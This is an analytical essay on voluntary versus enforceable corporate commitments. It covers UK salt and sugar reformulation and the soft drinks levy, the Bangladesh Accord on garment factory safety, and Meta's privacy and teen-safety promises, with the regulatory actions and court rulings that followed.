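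The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory if companies did not comply. The FSA tracked the salt content of products in a databank. The government also measured how much salt people ate by asking randomly selected adults to collect their urine for 24 hours. This is more reliable than asking people about their diets, because about 93% of the sodium a person eats leaves the body in urine.

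Common targets also made it less risky for each company to cut salt. A baker who cuts salt alone may lose customers to saltier bread, but if every large baker makes the same small cut, customers have little reason to switch. MacGregor and colleagues found no reports of lost sales. They add that in South Africa the same global companies preferred legal limits to voluntary targets.

Companies cut the salt in breakfast cereals by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25% between 2004 and 2011, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, a study of salt programmes in Britain and Australia. The salt in supermarket bread, the largest source of salt in the British diet, fell by 20% between 2001 and 2011. Recipe changes were probably not the only reason people ate less salt. After an FSA publicity campaign, the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less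 salt rose from 34% to 43%.

MacGregor and colleagues report that average salt intake fell 15%, from 9.5 g in 2003 to 8.1 g in 2011. All three researchers have ties to Consensus Action on Salt and Health, the campaign group that helped the FSA design the programme, and MacGregor chairs it. Later official figures show a smaller fall. *New PHE data on salt consumption levels*, a press release from Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, gives averages of 8.8 g in 2005/06 and 8.5 g in 2011.

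### The Responsibility Deal

After the 2010 election the new health secretary, Andrew Lansley, moved nutrition policy from the FSA to his own department, and the following year he launched the Responsibility Deal. Companies signed up to whichever pledges they liked, such as training chefs to use less salt, and reported on their own progress each spring. Some pledges required figures, but others required only a written description.

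Most of the campaign groups and charities that had joined soon left. They objected that the Deal put industry's interests first and that the government had not said what it would do if the pledges failed. With them gone, food companies dominated the committee that oversaw the food pledges.

Lansley wanted to drop the FSA's salt targets for 2012, according to MacGregor and colleagues. He kept them after campaigners lobbied him, but refused to set new ones. Some companies missed the 2012 targets, and the government did little about it. His successors published targets for 2017, but Unilever, McDonald's and Kellogg's did not publicly commit to them. Officials later found that companies had met just over half of the targets for the average salt content of food sold in shops.

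### Did salt intake fall more slowly after 2011?

Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019) tested whether the Deal had slowed the fall in salt intake. They used data from five national urine surveys between 2000/01 and 2014. In an interrupted time series analysis, they fitted one trend to the years before the policy change and another to the years after, then compared the slopes.

Before 2011, men's average daily salt intake was falling by 0.20 g a year and women's by 0.12 g. After that, the yearly falls were 0.11 g and 0.07 g. Both slowdowns were statistically significant. After eight years at the slower rates, men would be eating about 0.7 g more salt a day than on the old trend, and women about 0.4 g more.

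The researchers put these gaps into a computer model of the English population and estimated that the slowdown had caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2018. They projected a further 26,000 and 3,800 cases, respectively, by 2025 if nothing changed.

These estimates depend on the assumption that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the same rate. Alun Hughes, a professor at University College London, called this plausible but "impossible to verify" in comments for journalists published in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*. Cuts usually get harder once companies have made the easy ones. When Laverty and colleagues assumed that the old trend would have levelled off gradually, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases by 2018 dropped from 9,900 to 6,100. Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist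 at King's College London who has consulted for food companies, thought the estimated health effects "extraordinarily high" for such a small change in intake and doubted the link with stomach cancer.

It is also uncertain whether the slowdown began in 2011. The later trend rests on only two surveys, the first from the year the Deal began. Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, analysed the official data from 2005/06 to 2018/19 and found only one significant fall, between 2005/06 and 2008/09. Intake was flat after that, which suggests that progress stopped while the FSA was still in charge. Public Health England's averages, however, fell faster after 2011, by 0.5 g in three years to 8.0 g, compared with 0.3 g between 2005/06 and 2011. Each survey sampled only a few hundred people, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

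MacGregor and colleagues estimated that four years without new targets would lead to about 6,000 extra deaths, extrapolating from a fall of 1.4 g between 2005 and 2011. If the fall was really 0.3 g, their estimate is more than four times too high.

What companies did is stronger evidence against the Deal than the urine surveys are. By 2013, 46% of food companies' salt pledges included changing recipes, but Laverty and colleagues cite an independent evaluation that concluded the Deal had not prompted any of these changes. Average salt intake was 8.4 g a day in 2018/19, 40% above the recommended maximum.

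### A voluntary target for food and a tax on drinks

In 2016 the government challenged companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's intake, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. Companies that missed the target faced no penalty. Officials measured progress using sales data from a market research firm, and the firm's terms required them to ask each company's permission before publishing its results. Of the 106 businesses they asked, 58 agreed, 5 refused and 43 did not reply.

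In March of the same year the government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, a tax on manufacturers and importers of drinks with added sugar. It took effect in April 2018. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, a study of the levy's early effects, describes it as the world's first soft drinks tax with several tiers designed to make companies change their recipes. The rate was 24p a litre for drinks with at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml and 18p for those with between 5 g and 8 g. Drinks with less than 5 g were not taxed.

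A company that sells 10 million litres a year of a drink with 9 g of sugar per 100 ml would owe £2.4 million a year in tax. Cutting the sugar to 8.1 g would save it nothing, and cutting it to 7.9 g would save £600,000. At 4.9 g it would owe no tax, even though the drink would still contain more than half its original sugar. Companies had two years from the announcement to reach that level before they had to pay anything.

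Many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks. The levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million forecast, because so many drinks had already dropped below 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages*, a survey of fizzy drinks, found that the share of products with 8 g or more fell from 71% in 2014 to 18% in 2018.

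The table gives the fall in average sugar content, weighted by sales, for products sold in shops. The figures come from the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), the final report on the programme for food.

| Product | What companies faced | Period | Fall in average sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Tax from 2018 | 2015–2020 | 46% |
| Pre-packed milk drinks | Voluntary 20% target, with a threat of the levy | 2017–2020 | 29.7% |
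| Breakfast cereals | Voluntary 20% target | 2015–2020 | 14.9% |
| Yogurts | Voluntary 20% target | 2015–2020 | 13.5% |
| Biscuits | Voluntary 20% target | 2015–2020 | 3.1% |
| Chocolate | Voluntary 20% target | 2015–2020 | 0.9% |
| All foods in the programme | Voluntary 20% target | 2015–2020 | 3.5% |

Restaurants, cafés and takeaways did even less than the shops, cutting the sugar in their food by 0.2% between 2017 and 2020. The total weight of sugar sold in the programme's foods rose by 7.1%, because people bought more of them. Part of that increase came from the pandemic, when people ate more at home. Over the same period, the volume of soft drinks sold in shops rose by 21%, but the total sugar in them fell by 34%.

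Comparisons with an earlier baseline year don't show by themselves that the tax caused the fall, but other evidence makes it very likely. Before the levy, about 2% of soft drinks sold for home consumption, by volume, had between 4.5 g and 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, just under the tax threshold. Afterwards 10% did, according to Brogaard and Vyas (2026), in *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, a report from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British economic research institute. Companies that were simply following a change in customers' tastes would have had no reason to stop just under the threshold. Brogaard and Vyas also report that nearly 80% of the levy's effect on sugar intake came from new recipes, and the rest from customers switching drinks.

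### Are drinks simply easier to change than biscuits?

One objection to this comparison is that sugar is harder to replace in biscuits, where it provides much of the bulk and texture, than in drinks, where companies can use sweetener and water. Many low-sugar drinks were already on sale before the levy. Companies' record with biscuits supports the objection. Under the FSA, they had cut the salt in sweet biscuits by a quarter, so they could change the recipe when the ingredient made up a small part of it.

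Milk drinks were exempt from the levy, and their makers agreed to aim for a 20% cut in sugar instead. They cut it by 29.7% in three years. That figure excludes an allowance for the sugar naturally present in milk, so it overstates the cut compared with other drinks. Still, it suggests that drinks companies can make large cuts without paying a tax.

But the government had warned manufacturers that it would extend the levy to milk drinks if they missed the sugar target for those drinks, according to *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed*, a statement by the food campaign group Sustain. Cafés' freshly made milkshakes, which the levy would not have covered because it applies only to packaged drinks, had 12.7% more sugar in 2020 than in 2017. That comparison is weak, since officials had data on only 65 milkshakes in 2017 and 47 in 2020, and sugar in cafés' other milky drinks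 fell by 10.2%.

Differences in how hard products are to reformulate also do not explain the timing. Low-sugar drinks were as easy to make in 2014 as in 2017, yet only two companies, the supermarkets Tesco and Asda, had publicly announced plans to reduce the sugar in their fizzy drinks before the levy. The tax therefore probably caused most of the change in drinks, but a similar tax would not necessarily cut the sugar in biscuits by 46%. Cereal and yogurt makers made cuts several times larger than biscuit makers did, so some foods clearly had room to improve. But no British government has taxed sugar in food this way, and the UK government cites "significant practical difficulties" in doing so.

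### Changes since 2025

The levy gave companies no reason to cut sugar once a drink was below 5 g. In April 2025 the government proposed lowering the threshold to 4 g. Manufacturers replied that most drinks between 4 g and 5 g already had as little sugar as was technically possible, and doubted that customers would accept less. In November the government settled on 4.5 g, starting in January 2028, and promised no further changes to the levy before the next election.

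Brogaard and Vyas expect the new rules to achieve very little. They estimate a cut of 0.3 calories a day in the average person's intake, compared with 18 for the original levy. In their model, the change reduces sugar from soft drinks by 1.1% if companies reformulate as much as the government expects, and by 2.1% if none do. A company that cuts a drink's sugar from 4.9 g to 4.4 g removes little sugar and avoids the tax, so the price doesn't rise and customers have no new reason to choose a diet drink. Raising the tax on the sweetest drinks by 7p a litre would have the same average effect and do more for the households that eat the most sugar. BMJ Group's *Changes to UK soft drinks tax are a missed opportunity* reports that the government had considered a higher rate for drinks with at least 10 g but left it out of the consultation.

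From 2028 the levy will also cover milk drinks, with an allowance for the sugar naturally present in milk. Makers of these drinks had cut sugar by 32.4% by 2024, far more than the voluntary target. The government argued that the drinks still contained too much sugar and that exempting them was unfair to other soft drinks. Extending the levy may be good health policy, but it weakens future voluntary agreements by giving other industries reason to doubt that meeting a target will keep a tax away.

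The government still relies on a mixture of voluntary measures and regulation for food. Its 2025 health plan for England repeated a promise to restrict junk food advertising aimed at children. It also plans to make all large food businesses report their sales of healthier food, using standard measures, by the end of this Parliament. Companies could then no longer keep their results private by not answering a letter, as 43 did under the sugar programme.

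## Garment factories: the Bangladesh Accord as an enforceable contract

In May 2013, 43 clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions. Signing was voluntary, but it bound a company for five years. If a company broke the agreement, the unions could take the company to binding arbitration, a private hearing whose rulings ordinary courts will enforce. Smokers and people living near chemical plants had never had that power over the promises companies made to them.

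### Rana Plaza and the audits before it

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories. On 23 April 2013 workers saw cracks in the walls and raised the alarm, but were told the building was safe. It collapsed the next morning, killing 1,134 people, most of them women, according to *Thirteen years on* (2026) by the global union federation IndustriALL.

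Many brands that bought from Bangladesh already had codes of conduct for suppliers. They checked compliance through social audits, which are short visits in which an inspector reviews wages, hours and working conditions. Clean Clothes Campaign (2017), a network of labour groups, reports that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected the factories involved in virtually every mass-fatality disaster in the country's garment industry, including Rana Plaza.

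The audits failed partly because social auditors are seldom structural engineers and can't tell whether a building's columns will hold. But they also overlooked hazards that anyone could see. In 2013, 97% of the factories later covered by the Accord had gates that could lock workers in during a fire, according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018), a report by a Penn State labour scholar.

A brand or factory usually paid for the audit and decided who saw it. It had little reason to want bad news, because a serious fault could delay an order or raise its price. The same conflict of interest arises when AI companies hire their own auditors. Anner notes that few companies published detailed audits, and that joint schemes that did often left out the factory's name, so workers could not find out what an auditor had said about their building.

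### What the brands signed

Unions and campaigners had sought a binding agreement for two years before the collapse. Gap helped write an early version in 2011, but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. According to WSR Network (2017), a group that promotes agreements of this kind, campaigners targeted H&M and then its competitors after Rana Plaza, and the companies began to sign. By July 2015 the Accord had about 220 corporate members.

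The other signatories were two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a committee of three company and three union representatives ran the programme. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair, so the companies could not outvote the unions.

The committee appointed a chief inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of incompetence or misconduct. The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six more weeks to publish it with a repair plan.

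Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. Suppliers also had to keep paying workers for up to six months while a factory closed for repairs, and let them refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. The workers at Rana Plaza had no such protection. The full repair rules covered factories making about 65% of a brand's Bangladeshi goods. The rest received one limited inspection and came under the full rules only if it found a high risk.

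If a supplier refused to cooperate, the brand had to warn it and then stop buying from it. This worked as a sanction because every member had to do the same. Suppose a factory earns $400,000 a year from four equally large customers, and its repairs would cost $200,000. If one customer leaves, the owner loses $100,000 a year, so refusing the repairs saves money if the factory finds a replacement within two years. If all four must leave, the losses exceed the cost of the repairs after six months.

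The brands also had to agree commercial terms that made repairs "financially feasible" for their main suppliers. They could do this through loans, joint investments, donor money or direct payment, and the text set no minimum. They promised to keep orders at their previous volume for two years, but only where this was commercially viable. Each company paid a share of the programme's running costs, up to $500,000 a year. The budget was about $11 million a year, so the average contribution among 220 members was about $50,000.

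Either side could bring a complaint to the committee, which had 21 days to decide it. The loser could appeal to arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the result. A union could therefore collect from a European retailer without relying on the courts of Bangladesh.

### The North American alternative

Gap, Walmart, Target and other mostly American companies formed their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected its members' suppliers and pressed them to make repairs. But unions were not parties to it and could not take a member to arbitration. Labour groups complained that its members had made no legally binding commitment to pay for improvements.

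Workers in factories under both the Accord and the Alliance were safer after five years, according to Devex (2018), a news service on international development. Researchers found that 80% to 90% of the roughly 2,300 factories in the two programmes had dealt with the faults that inspectors found. That figure combines the two programmes, and some factories supplied members of both, so it can't show which did better. The Alliance's record is still a reason for caution about crediting arbitration with the repairs, because outside engineers and the threat of losing several large customers at once may be enough to get many of them done. The Accord also let unions take brands to arbitration, which they did twice.

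### Two brands in arbitration

IndustriALL and UNI began cases against two brands in July and October 2016. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and of failing to make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the tribunal rejected the brands' objection that it could not hear the claims, but kept the brands' names secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018).

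Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The first agreed in December 2017 to support repairs at its suppliers. The second agreed the next month to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 a factory, and $300,000 to a union fund for workers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Unions reach second settlement under Bangladesh Accord with an apparel brand*. Both had met the terms by June 2018.

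The settlements show that unions could make a multinational pay for neglecting its suppliers' safety, which no social audit had done. They are weaker evidence of what the contract required, because the tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken it. Enforcement was also slow, taking about a year and a half from the first filing to the first settlement. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that the unions' lawyers worked for free, and a poorer union without such help might never have brought a case.

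Anner argues that arbitration was mainly a deterrent, and that the two cases served as a warning to every other brand. This is plausible, but nobody can count the brands that kept their promises because they feared a claim.

### How much the factories repaired

By March 2018 inspectors had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed that 97,235 of them (74%) had been eliminated. They had called for the temporary evacuation of 50 buildings at severe risk of structural failure. Almost all factories had fixed the problem of lockable gates. The number of covered factories in mixed-use buildings like Rana Plaza had fallen from 155 to 79. The Accord had also barred its members from buying from 96 factories that failed to make repairs.

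These figures come from the Accord's own data, and there is no comparison group of similar factories outside it. Still, the timing is strong evidence that the Accord led factories to remove the gates, which had stayed in place through years of company audits and were gone within five years of the Accord. The 50 evacuations are better evidence of safety than the absence of another collapse, because such disasters, like reactor accidents, are rare anyway.

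By March 2018, however, 1,247 factories, more than three quarters of the total, had missed their original repair deadlines. Only 96 had lost their customers, so inspectors and brands evidently reserved this sanction, the harshest, for factories that refused outright to make repairs. By October 2018, factories had reported or proved that they had fixed 90% of the hazards found in their first inspections, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights (2020).

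The table shows remediation progress as of 30 June 2026, according to the *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) by the RMG Sustainability Council, the Bangladeshi body that now carries out the inspections.

| Type of hazard | Inspectors confirmed the repair | Including repairs awaiting a check |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 92% | 95% |
| Structural | 74% | 78% |
| Exits and escape routes | 75% | 89% |
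| Fire alarms and detection | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 52% | 63% |
| All fire, electrical and structural hazards | 81% | 88% |

The 90% reported in 2018 covered only hazards from first inspections and included repairs awaiting a check. The comparable figure for June 2026 is 87%. The overall figures overstate the factories' progress because they count a mislabelled switchboard the same as a missing alarm system. Thirteen years after Rana Plaza, inspectors had confirmed repairs to only slightly more than half of the faults in alarms and sprinklers, which are expensive to install. For more than a third of these faults, factories had not reported a repair. The council began publishing the separate figures only in 2026.

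### Wages, prices and who paid

The most serious objection to the Accord is that brands took credit for repairs that factory owners paid for. Anner found that the price American importers paid for Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by 13% after Rana Plaza. Cheaper cotton can't explain this, because cotton prices rose by 22% between 2015 and 2017 while trouser prices kept falling. In his survey of 223 factories, average profit margins fell by 13.3% between 2011 and 2016, to about 7.7% of sales. Brands were therefore asking suppliers to spend more on safety while paying them less for clothes.

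Some brands and donors did help. The International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* quotes one factory owner who received 75% of the cost of a fire safety system as a grant and the rest as an interest-free loan from a buyer. This is a single testimonial that the programme chose for its own website. Brands had spent more than $70 million on the programme by 2023 (International Accord, 2023), but this covered its running costs. Outsiders can't check whether a particular brand made repairs affordable, because the Accord kept secret which brands bought from which factories and how much they ordered. This made the duty to help pay much harder to monitor than the duty to inspect.

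The evidence on workers' pay is mixed. After the collapse, the government raised the minimum wage by 77%, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month. Anner reports that real wages then fell by 6.47%, but he measured the wage's value in dollars, and workers buy their food in taka.

The main economic study is *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023). It used six national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries chosen to resemble them. According to a summary by Evidensia, a research database, an early version found that women's wages rose at first but had fallen by about 20% by 2016, and that fewer women had contracts. The economists suggested that employers had recovered the cost of better conditions by paying women less. The published version seems to have been much more favourable.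 *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector* (Nagashima, 2024), a Japanese review, describes the improvement found in that version as dramatic. Neither version isolates the Accord's effect, because the minimum wage rose and buyers began paying closer attention at the same time.

Beyond safety, the Accord left prices and wages to the market. In November 2026, after a month of protests, a government board raised the minimum wage by 36%. In Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain*, a factory owner said of the international brands, "we cannot force them to pay more".

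### Factories outside the contract

The Accord was supposed to cover subcontractors, which brands had to include in their lists of suppliers. But when a factory secretly passes an order to a smaller workshop, the workshop stays off the list, and short delivery times encourage this. In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, part of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people, who could not escape because exits were locked. No signatory had listed the factory, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) and earlier statements published with it. The factory owners' association said the factory was not a member.

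Market pressure can't reach workshops that don't sell to well-known brands, so their workers depend on government inspectors. This is the strongest argument for handing the Accord's work to the state, which was the eventual aim of the 2018 version.

### Resistance and the handover

Factory owners had not signed the Accord, but they were subject to its inspections and sanctions. Some challenged it in the Bangladeshi courts. In 2019 their association agreed to let it operate for only 281 more days, according to the trade publication Just Style. In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections, with the government's backing and a board that included factory owners as well as brands and unions.

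FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported in 2021 that unions feared the brands' binding duties would disappear in the handover. The unions negotiated a new International Accord that year, which kept the contract between brands and unions but left inspections to the council. The unions can still bring a claim against a brand, but factory owners now have a say in how the inspectorate works.

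In November 2025 the Accord announced that its complaints system, which had covered only health and safety, would also cover wages, overtime and contracts. The factory owners' association told its members not to respond to letters about the new cases, according to Just Style (2025). By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and the council's board had approved a slower plan that would start with selected factories.

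### The position in 2026

In September 2026 the International Accord reached 300 corporate signatories, its highest number so far. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Accord started its second programme, in Pakistan, in 2023. Engineers have completed first inspections at all 450 factories listed in Pakistan, according to the International Accord's *Pakistan Accord Supplier Advisory Board Reaffirms Strong Support for Workplace Safety* (2026).

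However, each agreement expires, and companies can decline to sign the next one. When the Pakistan programme came up for renewal in January 2026, four brands, including Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, said they would not sign, according to IndustriALL (2026). Campaigners pointed out that inspectors had found lockable gates at a supplier of each company, according to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026). The unions could still protest, but they no longer had a contract to enforce against these brands in Pakistan.

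The Bangladesh programme expires on 31 December 2026. Brands and unions had been preparing since April to negotiate its renewal. At the start of December, the Accord's notice of 2027 fees was still marked "Subject to BSA Renewal", referring to the Bangladesh Safety Agreement.

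## Social media: apologies, codes of practice and court orders

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has made many public promises about privacy and safety. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has apologised several times when the company broke them or its users came to harm. Users never had a contract like the Bangladesh Accord, which let unions take a brand to arbitration, but American law treats a false promise to customers as deception, and government lawyers have sued Meta over its promises repeatedly since 2011. Their cases, together with leaked documents, make it possible to check what the company did after each apology.

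### When a broken promise becomes an offence

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. No general federal law requires a social network to let users control who sees their data, but a network that falsely tells users they have this control can break the law.

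The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it negotiates an order, which often lasts twenty years and which the company can accept without admitting fault. Violating the order is a separate offence, and the penalty per violation had passed $50,000 by 2025. State laws can be harsher on a first violation. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act doesn't require an earlier order and allows a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*.

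A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, because these laws mainly punish misleading statements rather than harmful products. Regulators also have to find out that a statement was false, and the company usually holds the evidence.

### The 2011 settlement

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users in eight ways. Facebook had told them that outside apps would receive only the information they needed to work, but apps could access almost everything. Facebook also did not tell users who limited their posts to friends that the apps their friends used could collect those posts. Zuckerberg wrote that day that he was "the first to admit that we've made a bunch of mistakes".

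Facebook paid no fine. It agreed to an order that prohibited false statements about privacy and required users' consent before Facebook overrode their settings. It also had to set up a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for twenty years.

Facebook chose and paid the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, subject to the FTC's approval. In its report for the two years to February 2017, PricewaterhouseCoopers concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period Facebook knew that an outside developer had passed on the data of millions of users but had not told the public. Like the social auditors who passed Bangladeshi factories, the assessors depended heavily on information from the company that was paying them.

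### Cambridge Analytica and the 2019 order

The developer, a researcher, had used a personality quiz to collect data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. Most belonged to friends of the people who took the quiz. He sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of the misuse in December 2015, but the public didn't find out until a whistleblower came forward in 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. The quiz had used the same access to friends' data that the FTC had complained about in 2011.

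Zuckerberg apologised in newspaper advertisements and then in Congress, where he said, "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry." He promised to audit apps that had collected large amounts of data and to cut off any app that a user had not opened for three months. Facebook had already ended most app access to data about users' friends in 2015. After the apology it restricted developers further and suspended tens of thousands of apps.

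Outsiders had no way to check whether Facebook kept its three-month promise. In July 2020 the company disclosed that about 5,000 developers had gone on receiving data after the deadline. Facebook had made a specific promise under intense public scrutiny and still failed to keep it fully for two years, though it found and reported the failure itself.

In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the earlier order. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty until then. A new order created a privacy committee of independent directors, gave the outside assessor more powers, and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, with penalties if he did so falsely. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it left Facebook's business of collecting data for advertising intact and protected its executives from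 liability for past violations.

In 2023 the FTC said Facebook had broken the new order too. It alleged that the company had misled parents about who could contact their children on its Messenger Kids app, and reported that the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. The FTC proposed to stop the company making money from minors' data. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court to block it. The assessor's criticism suggests that outside checking had become more demanding since 2017. But each round of enforcement took several years, while the company changed its products constantly.

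### Research on teenagers and the apology in the Senate

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. One 2019 slide said of Instagram, which Facebook owns, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such worries, and that on most other problems in the survey, more of the teenagers affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both findings were about what teenagers believed, which is weak evidence of what Instagram did to them, but they were still evidence that the company had information about risks it had not shared with parents.

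Zuckerberg did not apologise this time, and said the reports gave a false picture of the company. But within two weeks Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. It later added reminders to take a break and tools for parents. Outsiders could see these features but not whether they worked. According to an internal presentation from August 2022, after the features launched, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

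In 2023 New Mexico and a large group of other states sued Meta over harm to young people. The group's investigation followed the 2021 newspaper stories (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). At a Senate hearing on 31 January 2024, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to parents whose children had been harmed online. Zuckerberg stood, turned to them and said, "I'm sorry for everything you have all been through." He did not admit that the company had done anything wrong, and he went on to describe how much it invested in safety.

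In September 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message a teenager. The apology may have contributed, but the lawsuits were already under way and legislators were proposing new laws, so it is impossible to tell which pressure mattered most. A year later Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who has testified against the company, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with several research and campaign groups. They tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools and rated 64% as ineffective or no longer available, and 17% as working as described. Meta disputed the findings. The testers were critics of the company, but anyone could repeat their tests by opening an account.

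### Do apologies predict better conduct?

Research on corporate apologies mostly measures whether customers forgive a company, not whether the company changes. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked people to judge a job applicant accused of mishandling a tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant seemed to have made an error through ignorance, but less when the applicant seemed to have cheated on purpose. A company therefore has a reason to apologise for a mistake and deny dishonesty, even if it was dishonest. In 2011 and 2018 Zuckerberg apologised for mistakes, while the regulators alleged deception.

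Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment with Uber, described in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*. They sent different apologies to some of 1.5 million riders whose trips had been late, and tracked how much they spent afterwards. An apology alone did little, while one with a $5 coupon brought back some of the lost business. Repeated apologies after several bad trips could be worse than none. They argue that an apology acts as a promise to do better, so customers judge the next failure more harshly.

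This gives a company a reason to improve after apologising, but only if its customers notice the next failure and can leave. A rider notices a late car, but Facebook's users could not see which developers held their data, and leaving meant losing touch with friends who stayed. One company's history can't establish a general rule, but Meta's apologies were followed much more reliably by visible new features than by kept promises about what users couldn't see.

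### The 2026 verdicts

In 2026, juries considered some of these promises for the first time. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user known as KGM and ordered them to pay a combined $6 million, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

In March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled people in New Mexico about young users' safety. A federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it therefore sued Meta over the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than as a publisher.

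The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them otherwise. The jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). By comparison, about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram each month in early 2024.

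The trial revealed what Meta's staff had known. A June 2019 document about inappropriate contact with children reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to less time spent on the app.

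The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then heard a separate claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He found that problematic social media use was one cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people, though he noted evidence that family, poverty and many other factors also affect mental health. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. The total of $942 million is less than 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, according to AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

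According to News From The States, the judge repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech as reasons he could not order some of what the state wanted. He also declined to require age verification from Meta, saying it would be "inequitable and unduly injurious" when other social media companies did not have to do the same. Meta must instead improve its software for estimating users' ages in New Mexico and report on its progress twice a year.

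### The August settlement

On 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). Users under 18 get a daily time limit and a night-time block that only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from them and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The company denied the states' allegations. The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

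Some of the terms depend on Meta's competitors.

| Term | If Meta is alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Meta's total payment | About $11.8 billion | About $17.1 billion |

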